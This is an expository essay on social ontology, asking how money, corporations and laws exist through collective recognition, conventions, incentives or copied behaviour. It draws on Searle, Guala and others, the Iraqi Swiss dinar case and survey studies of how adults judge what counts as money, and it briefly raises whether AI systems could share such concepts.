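# Money, corporations and laws as shared concepts, and whether AI systems can share them

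## What makes a concept intersubjective?

Money, corporations and laws exist because groups of people treat them as existing. If people stopped doing so, a banknote would be just printed paper, and a corporation would be just a group of people. Social ontology is the field that studies such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) traces the field's central question to the Sophists, Greek philosophers of the fifth century BCE who argued over whether law, justice and language came from nature or from custom. Psychologists have since begun to study how ordinary people think about money and other institutions.

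An *intersubjective concept* is a concept of something that exists only because a group of people treats it as existing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the word in roughly this way in his book *Homo Deus*, and the LitCharts study guide *Intersubjective Reality* lists laws, corporations and nations as his examples. The philosopher John Searle wrote in *Social Ontology* (2006) that he had never seen a clear explanation of intersubjectivity and had no use for it. His complaint is fair if "intersubjective" means only "shared", since people also share the concept of a mountain. The concept of money is different because money, unlike a mountain, exists only if people treat it as existing.

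### Physical facts and institutional facts

A twenty-dollar bill has a size, a weight and a pattern of ink. A laboratory could list every such physical fact without finding that the bill is worth twenty dollars. Its value is an *institutional fact*, one that holds only within human institutions. Searle says that explaining it would take a long legal story about the US government, the Treasury and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, and that a crucial part of the story would be the attitudes of the people who use the bill. Scoring a touchdown is also an institutional fact. Searle's dog receives the same light as a human spectator and can see a man carry a ball across a line, but it cannot see him score a touchdown.

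The physical facts still matter a little. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, points out that nobody in a warm country could make money out of ice, and that a rock the size of the moon would not work either. Searle accepts that money should be easy to recognise and carry and hard to forge. Such constraints rule out some materials, but they do not make any of the remaining ones money.

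### The test of dependence

Here, something is *objective* if it exists regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. It is *subjective* if it exists only in the experience of one particular being, as a pain does. It is *intersubjective* if it exists only because a group treats it as existing. We can identify intersubjective things by asking whether they would still exist if everyone lost the concept of them.

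Mountains would still exist if everyone lost the concept of a mountain. So would headaches, since a newborn baby can have a headache without having the concept of one. If everyone lost the concept of money, banknotes would still exist, but they would no longer be money.

Searle uses a different rough test, which is whether a fact could have held if there had never been any conscious beings. This test separates money from mountains but not from headaches, because money and headaches both depend on minds. Searle warns that the test is not sufficient, largely for this reason.

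| | If there had never been conscious beings | If everyone lost the concept | If one onlooker stopped believing in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mountain | would exist | remains | remains |
| A headache | would not exist | remains | remains |
| A banknote, as money | would not exist | ceases to be money | remains money |

People can stop thinking about a concept for a while without losing it. If a merchant promises today to deliver goods next week, the obligation lasts through the night even when everyone involved is asleep, as Searle notes of promises generally.

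Not everything social depends on people having a concept of it. Khalidi, following the philosopher Amie Thomasson, gives the example of a recession. A recession requires trade and money, and money requires people who have the concept of money. But an economy can be in recession even if nobody in it has the concept of a recession, so that concept is not intersubjective.

Nobody has run the test on a whole society, though something like it happens on a smaller scale. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) considers a society that uses cowry shells as money and then switches to gold. The shells stop being money, although it remains true that they once were. People keep the concept of money but no longer accept the shells as an example of it. Harari said in an interview with the IMF (2024), the international lender, that when people stop believing in the story about money, "everything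 collapses". His example, the rise and fall of Bitcoin's value, is weak because a currency that has lost half its value is still a currency.

### Why it is not a matter of opinion

Whether a given note is money depends on what the community thinks, not on any one person's opinion. Someone who decides that dollars are worthless will find that shops still accept them and that the rent is still due, because one person's doubt hardly affects the community's attitudes.

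Searle explains this by separating two senses of "objective". A claim is objective if anyone can check it, as with Rembrandt's birth in 1606, but it is a matter of opinion that he painted better than Rubens. A thing is objective if it exists independently of anyone's feelings, as mountains do and itches do not. Money depends on human attitudes to exist, yet anyone can check that this piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill, and a person who believes otherwise is, in Searle's words, "simply mistaken".

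Khalidi doubts Searle's claim that money can be subjective in its way of existing while facts about it are objective. Sherlock Holmes exists only in people's minds, so it is not an objective fact about the world that he lived at 221B Baker Street. If money were subjective in the same way, facts about money should not be objective either. Khalidi therefore proposes that we stop calling money subjective. Tigers could not exist without life, yet nobody thinks this makes them less real, and he argues that money's dependence on minds should not make it less real either. The dispute is mostly over the label, since both philosophers hold that people can be right or wrong about money. But the contrast with Holmes does count against calling money a story or a fiction, as Harari and others do.

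### The kind and the instance

So far "money" has meant both the kind, money, and an instance of it, such as a particular note. The two depend on people in different ways, and they are connected by a *constitutive rule*, a rule that makes a kind of thing or action possible. Searle gives its form as "X counts as Y in context C". In the usual example, a bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* contrasts such rules with regulative ones like the rules of etiquette, which govern things that people could do anyway. For example, people ate before there were table manners, but checkmate is possible only because of the rules of chess.

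Under the rule, the explanation of why a particular banknote is money has two steps. *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* uses the example of a bill called Billy. Billy is money because it satisfies the condition in the rule, and the rule is in force because people accept it. Nobody needs to have any attitude towards Billy itself. Khalidi repeats Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that falls straight from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards. It is still a ten-dollar bill, even though no one ever sees it or thinks about it.

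People can also make the opposite mistake and take something for money when it isn't. Suppose a forger makes a perfect twenty, and a hundred people accept it and spend it before it falls apart. It was counterfeit the whole time, because the rule covers only bills from the Bureau. According to the Boston Fed's *Making Money Keeps Getting Easier*, an estimated third of the paper currency in circulation in the United States by the time of the Civil War was counterfeit. If money were whatever people take for money when they trade, none of those notes could have been fake.

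A community can be wrong about its own money, but only within limits. Thomasson argues that if a community accepts certain conditions as enough to make something money, it cannot discover that they were not enough, because its acceptance is what made them enough. Gold is different, because everybody could turn out to be wrong about its nature. A community can still be wrong about whether a particular bill meets the conditions it has accepted.

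For some kinds, each instance must itself be recognized. Khalidi's examples are prime ministers and permanent residents. Nobody can become prime minister unnoticed, whereas the bill under the floorboards is money even though nobody has noticed it. The same status can work either way. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) describes a football team whose members may simply agree that a certain player is captain, or may accept a rule that the most experienced player is captain. Under the rule, the team could have a captain before anyone had worked out who it was.

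### Status, power and recognition

A knife cuts because its edge is sharp, but a banknote pays for bread because people recognise it as money. Paying is therefore a *status function*, which a thing or person can perform only because people recognise it as having a certain status. Searle illustrates how a physical function can become a status function with a village that builds a wall around its houses to keep people out. Over the years the wall crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the stones still keep people out because the villagers treat the line as a boundary that they may not cross.

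The villagers have kept a prohibition, which is an example of a *deontic power*. Deontic powers are the rights, duties, permissions and authority that come with a status. The owner of land has authority over it and a duty to pay the taxes on it. A corporation can sign contracts, make a profit and run up debts for which its officers and shareholders are not personally liable.

Corporations are also hard to fit into the formula "X counts as Y". A company has officers and a postal address, but none of these is the company. Searle, who credits the point to the philosopher Barry Smith, concludes that a legal declaration can create a corporation without there being any object that counts as one. Similarly, Thomasson observes that a law comes into being when legislators raise their hands under the right conditions, but the law is neither the hands nor the paper. Money can also exist without notes,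 provided that there are records of how much each person has. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, a published exchange with Searle, Smith argues that a blip on a computer disk represents money but is not itself money, and Searle later agreed. Sinha (2015), in *Language and other artifacts*, distinguishes a cup, which *counts as* a cup, from a picture, which *stands for* what it depicts. In these terms, a banknote counts as money, and a ledger entry stands for an amount of it.

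These powers would have little effect without *collective recognition*. A community collectively recognises something when it treats it as having a status, whether or not its members approve. People who detest a tax law still recognise it as law when they look for loopholes in it. How far a status extends depends on who recognises it. Searle cites the economist Hernando de Soto's example of families in Egypt and elsewhere who hold land without title deeds. Their neighbours treat the land as theirs, but no bank will lend against it. Sometimes a court has to decide whose recognition matters. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, describes the Mabo case, in which the Meriam people claimed title to land on Mer Island and the state of Queensland replied that native title had never existed there. The High Court of Australia considered the islanders' permanent buildings, named villages and customs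 about who was to live where. In 1992 it ruled that native title could exist.

Theorists disagree about what recognition consists of. Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that Searle treats it as something a group does together, which can't be reduced to recognition by each member, while rival theories explain it through individual habits and expectations. Some of these theories also appeal to *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a central bank writes privately to every shopkeeper to say that an old note will lose its value on Friday. Each shopkeeper knows this, but may wonder whether the others do, and may hope to pass the note on. If the bank instead announces the change on television during a football final, everyone knows and can assume that everyone else does too, so the note immediately becomes hard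 to spend.

### Content and conception

A *concept* is what a person uses to think about a kind of thing. Someone who has the concept of money can want money, count it and be wrong about it. The concept's *content* is what it refers to, in this case money. The person's *conception* is the set of beliefs they attach to the concept.

A banker's conception of money includes interest rates, reserves and the fact that most money is not cash. A small child may believe that cash machines make the notes, and that five coins are always worth more than one note. Their conceptions hardly overlap, yet the child's mistakes are about money. If her word "money" referred to something else, such as whatever comes in countable pieces, her belief about the five coins might well be true, and the banker would have nothing to correct. To disagree, they must be thinking about the same thing. One explanation of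 how the child can think about money is social externalism, the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on how their language community uses the word.

A conception can even leave out the fact that makes the concept intersubjective. Thomasson notes that someone may know that cowry shells are money without knowing that they are money only because people accept them as money. A whole society may believe that God appointed its king, when in fact its own acceptance keeps him on the throne.

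They can also think about an institution without helping to sustain it. In another of Thomasson's examples, a foreigner points at a pile of dollar bills and coins a word for whatever has the same institutional features. The word refers to money, though the foreigner knows almost nothing about money and plays no part in its existence. If everyone were in the foreigner's position, there would be no money for the word to refer to.

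This leaves two questions. How do humans share such concepts, if a banker and a child can both think about money while agreeing on so little? And could AI systems share concepts with humans in the same way, or would they remain in the position of the foreigner? The second question matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants. These humans would do what the ants wanted, by the ants' own concepts, rather than follow human ideas of a good life for an ant. An AI system aligned with people in this way would have to act by human concepts, and would need those of money, ownership and contracts almost immediately.

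## What keeps money, corporations and laws in existence?

A banknote is money only while people recognise it as money. Theorists disagree about what this recognition involves and why people keep it up. Searle explains it by what people accept together, while others appeal to what each person expects the rest to do, to incentives, or to habits that people copy from one another. They also disagree about whether agreement is enough, for example whether shells would be money in a village just because everyone there agreed that they were.

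### Searle: accepting a status together

Searle begins with *collective intentionality*, the capacity to share attitudes and act together. In philosophy, "intentionality" means the way a belief, desire or intention is about something. A violinist in an orchestra intends to play her part, but only as part of *our* playing the symphony. Searle considers collective intentionality a biological capacity that many species have, and he calls any fact involving it a social fact. Social facts can therefore exist without money, as when a wolf pack hunts together.

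People can also assign functions together, as when a group uses a log as a bench, just as one person can use a stump as a chair. The log works as a bench because of its shape, whereas a status function depends on recognition alone. People can apply the rule "X counts as Y in C" to its own results. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making that promise counts as undertaking a contract. Institutions depend on one another. For example, the university that employs Searle pays money into his bank account, and he uses it to pay his taxes.

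Statuses matter because of the deontic powers that come with them. Searle writes the basic operation as follows, where S is a person and A is an action:

*We accept (S has power (S does A)).*

A community that accepts someone as president accepts that she may command the armed forces and must deliver a yearly address. Obligations like the yearly address are negative powers. People who recognise these powers have reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. A driver who recognises a parking fine has a reason to pay it, even if she would rather keep the money. People also want money and high office, but Searle argues that neither would be worth having unless other people recognised the powers that come with it.

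Language is essential to the theory. Nothing in the paper of a banknote marks it as money, so people have to represent it as money, in words or other symbols. Often they do so with a *declaration*, an utterance that makes something true by saying that it is true, as when a government declares war. Some declarations follow an inquiry. For example, a court finds that the defendant did what the prosecution alleged and then pronounces him guilty.

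In his later work Searle gave declarations a larger role, and critics thought he had gone too far. The philosopher Colin McGinn, whom Tieffenbach quotes, asked why anyone should have to say that something is money if everybody already regards and uses it as money. Searle can answer that he means language in a very broad sense, so that villagers who price their goods in shells are already representing the shells as money, without any ceremony. But this answer makes his claim about declarations much weaker, because it lets ordinary use take the place of a declaration.

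Another complaint is that Searle describes particular currencies but never says what money is. Hindriks (2024), in *The Social Ontology of Money*, answers this complaint by splitting the constitutive rule in two. A *base rule*, which differs between currencies, gives the local conditions for being money, such as coming from a certain printer. The *status rule*, which is the same for all currencies, gives the powers that money confers, such as the power to settle a debt.

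On Searle's theory, agreement can give someone the right to buy bread, but it cannot give anyone the skill to perform surgery. This is why licences for surgeons and drivers normally depend on a test of ability.

### Statuses without a physical bearer

The formula "X counts as Y" is hard to apply to corporations and electronic money, where there is no X. This is a serious problem for money, because notes and coins make up only a fraction of all money.

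Barry Smith gives further cases in his half of *The Construction of Social Reality*. A debt can exist without paperwork, and a written IOU only records the debt. Smith also imagines a valuable Dutch painting whose owner met representatives of the Lucca family in a room in Amsterdam about a hundred years ago. Ninety years later the painting turns up in the family's cellars in Genoa. After a ten-year investigation, the family receives documents of ownership because nobody else has a competing claim. If the Luccas are the rightful owners now, they were also the owners during the ninety years when no document recorded their ownership.

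Searle replies that the formula is only a mnemonic. People may need a physical act to create a status, but not to maintain it. A promise, for example, outlasts the words that made it. More generally, he argues that the powers belong directly to people. Blindfold chess has no pieces, so having a queen just means being able to make certain moves. Likewise, having a thousand dollars means having the power to buy things, and banknotes only mark how much of that power someone has. A payment reduces the buyer's power to buy and increases the seller's. In a corporation, the people who count as its president or stockholders have the corresponding powers and duties.

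Hindriks thinks this leaves too much unexplained. If the status of electronic money is not attached to anything, it is unclear how money can have effects, such as causing a bank run. One proposal is that money is an abstract object, like a number. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis hold in *Developing the Incentivized Action View of Institutional Reality* (2014) that people who trade in modern state-issued money are trading an abstract ability to acquire goods and services.

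In later work that Hindriks discusses, they imagine a prison where cigarettes are money and the inmates are honest and have excellent memories. A guard steals five cigarettes from one inmate, and the others decide to treat that inmate as if he still had them. He has lost cigarettes but no money, so the cigarettes seem to have been only a way of keeping count. Hindriks answers that if the inmates were more forgetful and less honest, the victim would have lost money too. Hindriks adds that abstract objects do not seem able to cause anything, whereas money clearly can.

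The philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed instead that money is a property of people, a kind of social power. A security guard will stop a customer who leaves with a sweater without paying, but not one who has paid for it. Hindriks accepts this view for electronic money but not for cash. If someone throws his banknotes into the air and says that they will belong to whoever catches them, the notes are still money while they are in the air, but nobody has the power to spend them. Hindriks concludes that money is sometimes an object and sometimes a property of a person. His conclusion supports Searle's answer about bank balances, but not Searle's claim that banknotes are only markers.

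The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris holds that a social object is an act that people have recorded on paper, in a computer or in memory. Records do help institutions last, since people can inspect and change a document long after a spoken promise has faded, as Smith (2014) notes in *Document Acts*. But the Lucca painting is a problem for the strong form of Ferraris's view, because the family owned it for ninety years without a document.

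The Luccas owned the painting during those years without anyone having to agree that they did. People accepted general rules of ownership, and those rules, together with what had happened in Amsterdam, made the family the owner. Searle would add that there is no truth about who owns a painting apart from the rules people accept.

### Expectations: why people go on accepting money

The people of a village could all agree that shells would make excellent money, and a baker there might still refuse a shell because she suspects that the miller will not take it from her. Knowing that he also thinks shells are a good idea does not help her much, because she needs to know whether he will accept the shell.

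The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on such expectations in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regularity is a convention in a group if its members follow it, expect one another to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked, and all this must be common knowledge. Driving on the right is a convention by this definition. It requires no promise or meeting, and drivers need not think of themselves as doing anything together.

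What Hindriks calls equilibrium theories draw on Lewis's work. They treat institutions as stable patterns of behaviour and explain them by people's preferences and expectations. Money is useful because barter requires a double coincidence of wants. A fisherman can trade fish for a farmer's eggs only if the farmer wants fish. If everyone accepts the same token, this problem disappears, but each person has a reason to accept the token only if enough others do.

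Suppose a baker can sell a loaf, worth 4 to her, for a token. If the next trader accepts the token, she will get goods worth 10, and if not, she will get nothing. If the probability that the trader accepts it is *p*, she gains 10*p* − 4 on average, so she should take the token only if *p* is greater than 0.4.

If everyone accepts tokens, *p* is 1 and the baker gains 6 by accepting them. If nobody does, *p* is 0 and she loses 4 by accepting them. Everyone accepting and everyone refusing are therefore both equilibria, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

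The tipping point is an expected acceptance rate of 40 per cent. If traders expect half of the others to accept, they gain 1 on average by accepting, so more of them accept and expectations rise. If they expect only 30 per cent to accept, they lose 1 on average by accepting, so they refuse and expectations fall. The same villagers, with the same opinion of the same tokens, could therefore end up with or without money, depending on what they initially expect each other to do.

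More generally, if the token costs *c* and buys goods worth *v*, the tipping point is *c*/*v*. If the goods were worth only 5, for example, the baker would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that she could spend the token.

The tipping point also changes if the token has another use. Suppose the government accepts tokens for taxes, so a token that no trader will take still saves its holder *u* in tax. The average gain is then 10*p* + *u*(1 − *p*) − 4.

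| Probability that others accept (*p*) | Gain if the token has no other use | Gain if it is worth 2 in taxes | Gain if it is worth 5 in taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A tax value of 2 lowers the tipping point from 0.4 to 0.25. With a tax value of 5 there is no tipping point, because the baker gains by accepting the token even if no other trader will take it. This fits the *credit theory* of money, which Hindriks summarises as the view that states introduced money to make it easier to pay taxes. The rival *commodity theory* starts from goods that people value for their own sake, such as gold. That value would have the same effect in the calculation as the tax.

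A regularity in behaviour does not by itself give anyone rights, however. A shopkeeper who takes a customer's money and keeps the goods has done something unexpected, but he also owes her the goods. Hindriks accepts that equilibrium theories neglect these rights and obligations, and that theories like Searle's, which start from rules, neglect behaviour. He and Francesco Guala therefore combine the two. In their theory, an institution is a set of *rules in equilibrium*, meaning rules for what to do that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do.

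People still need to know which of the possible rules others are following, and signals such as traffic lights, police uniforms and wedding rings help. Guala gives the example of a junction in Paris where drivers could use the calendar instead of a traffic light, with those from the Rue Danton giving way on even days and those from the Boulevard Saint-Germain on odd days. A government's announcement that certain notes are money can work in the same way, by leading everyone to expect others to accept those notes. In the baker's village, an announcement that raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 would be enough to get the tokens into use. But Guala holds that a declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be money. People may start using shells without one, and they may ignore an official currency.

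If inflation makes an official currency worthless and people turn to something else, Guala says that the old notes are no longer money, although they are still the official currency and many people would go on calling them money. He accepts this awkward consequence because he thinks notes and coins are artefacts that can be money but need not be. His disagreement with Searle is therefore real, since for Guala what matters in the end is whether people use the notes as money, not whether they accept that the notes have that status.

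### Incentives in place of status

Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?* (2011), do without statuses. They replace "X counts as Y in C" with a formula in which a person S has an incentive to act in manner Z towards an object X. A traffic light is a set of lights at which drivers have an incentive to stop or go. Money is whatever people have an incentive to acquire for exchange rather than for consumption. They use "incentive" for any reason for acting that comes from human action or belief, including fear of punishment, self-interest and moral conviction.

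They illustrate the idea with two castaways on an island. Alex and Bob quarrel, and each threatens to beat the other up if he crosses a line between two rocks. If both believe the threats, they stay on their own sides, and the island has a border. Each man needs only to understand what the line is, what crossing it is and how likely he is to get hurt, and neither has thought "we accept this line as our border".

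Money can arise in a similar way. Alex, Bob and a third castaway, Carol, live by barter, and none of them smokes. Alex announces that he will now sell three shirts for twenty cigarettes instead of a chicken, and he makes a fine cigarette case to show that he is serious. Bob and Carol now have a reason to accept cigarettes, because they can buy shirts with them. Because Bob and Carol will accept cigarettes, Alex has a further reason to accept them too. Alex could also have given cigarettes the kind of value that the tax gives the baker's token, by demanding one from each of the others every month and threatening to punish anyone who did not pay.

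This account is attractive partly because it avoids a circular definition. If money is whatever people collectively accept as money, we still do not know what they are accepting it as. Searle answers that "money" belongs to a network of practices such as buying, selling and owning, and that it is fine to explain one of them by the others. Butchard and D'Amico defend him in *Alone Together* (2015), arguing that there is no circle because a person can grasp one practice in the network independently of the others. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis reply in *The Incentivized Action View of Institutional Facts and the Searlean View* that the same question arises about every practice in the network.

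Smit and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by defining ownership without institutional terms. A person owns a thing if others have an incentive not to interfere with that person's use of it. Exchange is then a transfer of ownership, and money is what people acquire in order to exchange it. If this definition of ownership works, they can explain money without first explaining the state.

Butchard and D'Amico also object that incentives cannot account for actions that people perform strictly together, such as taking a walk. Smit and colleagues answer that incentives do not have to account for these actions. They do not deny that people have joint intentions, and they allow that a joint decision may create an incentive. They claim only that money or a border could also arise without a joint decision, as on the island. This is a good reply, because Searle's claim is about all institutional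 facts, and a single counterexample would refute it.

The definition of ownership is more open to objection. Smit and colleagues accept that a selfish castaway strong enough to take whatever he likes owns everything on the island. Most people would say that he merely controls it. A case Smith used against Searle makes the difficulty clearer. A man murders the owner of a house, buries her under the cellar floor and alters the property register, so everyone believes the house is his. Nobody has an incentive to interfere with him, yet he does not own the house.

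Searle can explain why the murderer is not the owner. The community's rules set conditions for ownership, and the murderer does not meet them, whatever people believe. Smit and colleagues could reply that the neighbours would act differently if they knew the truth. But ownership would then depend on the incentives people would have if they applied the rules correctly, so the explanation would still rely on the rules.

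### Institutions as copied behaviour

Large organisations raise a different problem, because their members often know little about how the organisations work. Stotts (2026), in *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions*, starts from cases in which shared beliefs exist without the institution, or the institution without the shared beliefs. Her theory covers complex organisations such as governments, churches, universities and the Yamaha Corporation, but not laws.

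In one of Stotts's cases, a sports league announces a new body of physicians who will attend every match and stop play when it becomes too dangerous. The league's leaders and the spectators all believe this is happening, but no physician ever attends a match, and nobody ever stops one. Stotts concludes that the body of physicians does not exist, although everyone agrees that it does.

In another case, half of a country believes candidate A won the election and half believes candidate B did. A won under the country's long-standing electoral process and goes on to govern, and the government works as smoothly as before. The institution has a definite leader even though people disagree about a basic fact of it.

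Stotts therefore defines an institution by what people do. Their behaviour must fall into roles, such as professor and student, that together produce some result. The people in each role must copy some of their behaviour from earlier holders of the role, and at least one role must have passed from one person to another. There must also have been other, equally accessible ways of organising people to produce the same result. An ant colony is not an institution, because ants do not learn their roles by copying other ants. Stotts agrees that people's intentions help cause the behaviour, but she leaves them out of the definition. She accepts that machines without consciousness could in principle have an institution if they could copy one another.

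A defender of Searle could say that the physicians had the authority to stop matches but never used it. Hindriks has similarly argued that an institution can exist while nobody is acting in it, as the papacy does between one pope's death and the next one's election. Stotts replies that in this case only one role is vacant and the rest of the institution carries on. Her reply answers the papacy example but does not show that unused authority is no authority, and she concedes that the watchdog is probably the most controversial of her cases.

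New corporations are a harder case for Stotts. A company registered this morning can already sign contracts and run up debts, but by her definition it is not yet an institution, because no role in it has passed to anyone else. She can call it a social structure that may become one, and she stresses that such a structure can be perfectly legitimate. But the law gives a new company the same powers as an old one. Copying helps to explain how an organisation survives changes of staff, while Searle's declarations better explain how a corporation begins. The founders' agreement is still not enough, because the declaration works only if courts, banks and officials already act on the rules of incorporation.

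### Setting up a kind and being an instance of it

The phrase "agreement is enough" can mean that people agree on what it takes to be money, or that they agree that a particular note is money. The philosopher Brian Epstein calls the facts that set the conditions for belonging to a kind its *anchors*, and the facts that make a particular thing meet those conditions its *grounds*. In the earlier example of the bill called Billy, people's acceptance of the rule is an anchor, and the fact that Billy came from the right printer is a ground.

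The Stanford Encyclopedia gives examples of kinds that are social in only one of these ways. A crowd has social grounds, because it consists of people who have come together, but nobody had to set up crowds as a kind. Some commodity money has a social origin without social grounds. If a community makes a rule that any ounce of gold is money, whether a lump of metal counts as money under that rule depends only on its chemistry and weight. Modern state-issued money is social in both ways, because people set up the rule and a note counts as money only if the right institution issued it.

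This helps with social facts that nobody recognises, such as the unnoticed recession that Thomasson and Khalidi discuss. A recession depends on collective attitudes only indirectly, through money and trade, so economists can discover it afterwards. Stotts thinks that a court system can be racist in much the same way. If it gives one group harsher sentences, it is racist even if most of its judges and lawyers believe it is just. She argues that her other two cases do not fit this pattern. Thomasson's approach explains how some institutional facts can exist without people having accepted them, but in the watchdog case people accept something that is not true.

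Epstein also doubts that attitudes alone set up social kinds. He thinks there are many kinds of anchor, including some that are not facts about individual people. In *Collective Attitudes and the Anthropocentric View*, Gallotti agrees that there may be many, but points out that this is no reason to exclude collective attitudes. He thinks we cannot judge how much these attitudes contribute until we know how people come to share them, and he expects much of the answer to come from experiments on how people coordinate their thoughts and movements.

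### A currency that its government abandoned

The history of the Iraqi dinar helps decide between some of these theories. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq imported its banknotes from Britain, where the printers used plates made in Switzerland. Sanctions ended the supply, and Saddam Hussein's government began to print notes of poorer quality at home. In 1993 it withdrew the most important of the old notes and gave people a short time to exchange them. In the Kurdish north, which the government no longer controlled, people went on using the old notes, which became known as Swiss dinars, for ten years. During that time no central bank issued them or promised to redeem them. Yet when Iraq introduced a new currency in 2003, holders received 150 new dinars for each Swiss dinar and one for each dinar printed under Saddam.

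A government declared these notes to be money and later declared that they no longer were, but the second declaration made no difference in the north. This is evidence against any theory that money needs the continuing support of an official declaration. It does not refute Searle, who can say that people in the north still collectively accepted the notes, but he would need to explain why they did.

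Equilibrium theories can explain why traders accepted the notes. Each trader took them because other traders did, and since nobody could print any more, holders had little reason to fear that new notes would erode their value. Some people may also have hoped that a future government would honour the notes, which is also an expectation about what others will do. Smit and colleagues' account fits equally well, because other traders' willingness to take the notes was an incentive to acquire them.

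Zimbabwe's hyperinflation was almost the opposite case, since the government kept supporting a currency that had lost nearly all its value. Smit and colleagues argue that the Zimbabwean dollar was still money when inflation ran into the millions. The government paid its soldiers and officials in it, accepted it for income tax, banned other currencies and made it a crime to refuse it. These measures gave people reasons to accept the notes even without confidence in their value. On Guala's view, the notes would have stopped being money once people switched to something else, regardless of the law.

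The recognition a currency depends on may be quite local. According to Smit and Buekens, Somaliland governs itself, defends its borders and issues its own currency, although no state officially recognises it as a country. A shopkeeper there has to know whether her suppliers will accept the notes, and the opinion of foreign governments matters to her only if it affects what those suppliers do.

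## How do adults decide whether something is money?

Searle thinks money depends on what people recognise as money, and Guala thinks it depends on what they use as money. Neither philosopher built his theory by asking people, but Guala has since done so in four studies with the psychologists Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil. They gave short stories and questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The researchers expected people to go by an object's current place in society, but suspected that what its maker intended it for would also matter.

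### Old dollars and new shells

In Study 1, 195 people read a story set in "post-America", where a virus has destroyed American society, along with the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. Descendants of that society live among the rubble. They trade shells for goods, keep track of costs in shells and expect other people to accept shells. They use nothing else in these ways. Some readers, chosen at random, read about cigarettes instead. Later in the story, the community switches from shells to cigarettes, or from cigarettes to shells.

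Before and after the switch, respondents saw pictures of a dollar bill, a shell and a cigarette, and rated three statements about each from 1 (total disagreement) to 6 (total agreement). The researchers were interested in the ratings for "This is money". The other two statements checked that respondents had understood the story.

| Average rating | "This is money" | "This counts as money in post-America" | "This was created for the purpose of being money" |
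|---|---|---|---|
| Old dollar bill | 3.75 | 1.57 | 5.12 |
| Shell or cigarette in use | 4.48 | 5.61 | 2.10 |
| Shell or cigarette not in use | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.48 |

Most people had a definite view on whether the dollars were money, although the average rating was a middling 3.75. About 37 per cent gave the highest possible rating and 28 per cent the lowest. Those who denied that the old dollars were money accepted the objects in use as money 94 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those who thought the dollars were still money.

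When respondents rated the dollar bill first, before they knew what else they would judge, 58 per cent still chose one of the two extreme ratings. This suggests that comparing dollars with shells was not the only reason people chose the extremes.

Another worry is that the respondents, who spend real dollars every day, may have found it hard to think of them as anything but money. So in Study 2 the researchers invented a currency. The 206 respondents read about Vawnsie Island, where people use X-shaped objects as money, called "kayan". After a change of regime, the islanders switch to shells. The average rating for "This is kayan" was 3.68 for the old objects and 4.32 for the shells, similar to the earlier results.

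Across the two studies, about 40 per cent of people accepted only the objects the community currently used as money. About 30 per cent accepted both those objects and the old currency, and 25 per cent accepted only the old currency. In Study 2 the researchers also asked about education, training in economics, politics, age, gender, race, and income now and in childhood. None of these predicted how people answered, not even training in economics, even though economics textbooks define money by what it does.

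Some respondents may have taken "kayan" as the name of the X-shaped objects, in the way that "franc" is the name of a French coin. An old franc is still a franc, though nobody can spend it. The check question somewhat supports this reading, since respondents gave the old objects 2.71 for "counts as kayan on Vawnsie Island now", well above the 1.57 for dollars in post-America. Study 2 is therefore weaker evidence than Study 1 that people go by original purpose when they decide what is *money*.

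### Recognition, use and original purpose

Study 1 cannot show whether people side with Searle or Guala, because participants could assume that the people of post-America both used the shells and thought of them as money.

In Study 3, 198 people judged eight objects that covered every combination of three features. The features were whether someone had made the object as a means of payment, whether people traded it for goods, and whether local norms and the government treated it as a means of payment. The researchers called this last feature recognition. One object was a 500-dollar bill from the 1930s, which had been money but was no longer recognised or used as such. Recognition and use do not always occur together in real life either. People recognise one-cent euro coins as money but rarely pay with them, and prisoners who are not allowed to hold cash have traded stamps and packets of ramen.

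Recognition raised the rating by 2.03 points on average, use by 1.22 and original purpose by 1.14. The midpoint of the scale was 3.5.

| Features of the object | Average rating as money |
|---|---|
| Original purpose only | 3.07 |
| Use only | 3.17 |
| Recognition only | 3.86 |
| Original purpose and use | 4.17 |
| Original purpose and recognition | 5.09 |
| Use and recognition | 5.15 |

Recognition was the only feature that could raise an object above the midpoint by itself, and it barely did. But it was not necessary, because people also tended to accept an object without it that had both of the other features.

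The researchers then statistically sorted the respondents into groups with similar answers, and found two. Both groups cared about recognition, but they differed over objects that had use without it. The larger group, 58 per cent of the sample, gave these objects low ratings, while the other 42 per cent treated use as enough and rated them highly. If prisoners traded ramen without any norm that made it a means of payment, most of the larger group would say the ramen was not money, and most of the smaller group would say it was.

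Searle's theory therefore matches how ordinary people think better than Guala's does. But the study's description of recognition combined local norms with the government's rules, which is not quite what Searle means by recognition. We also cannot tell which of the two persuaded participants. They can differ, as they did when Iraqi Kurds kept using notes that the government had withdrawn. It is also hard to imagine a society in which people regularly pay with an object that no local norm treats as payment, so participants may have pictured occasional or furtive trades. Guala and colleagues similarly suggest that people may see use without recognition as accidental and so less likely to last.

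Original purpose mattered less here than in the earlier studies, perhaps because two of the three features concerned the present and the McKinley bill went out of use long ago. The researchers also mention another possible explanation for the effect of purpose. People may call a recently abandoned currency money because it could easily become money again. The researchers cannot test this with their data.

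### What comes to mind when people think of money

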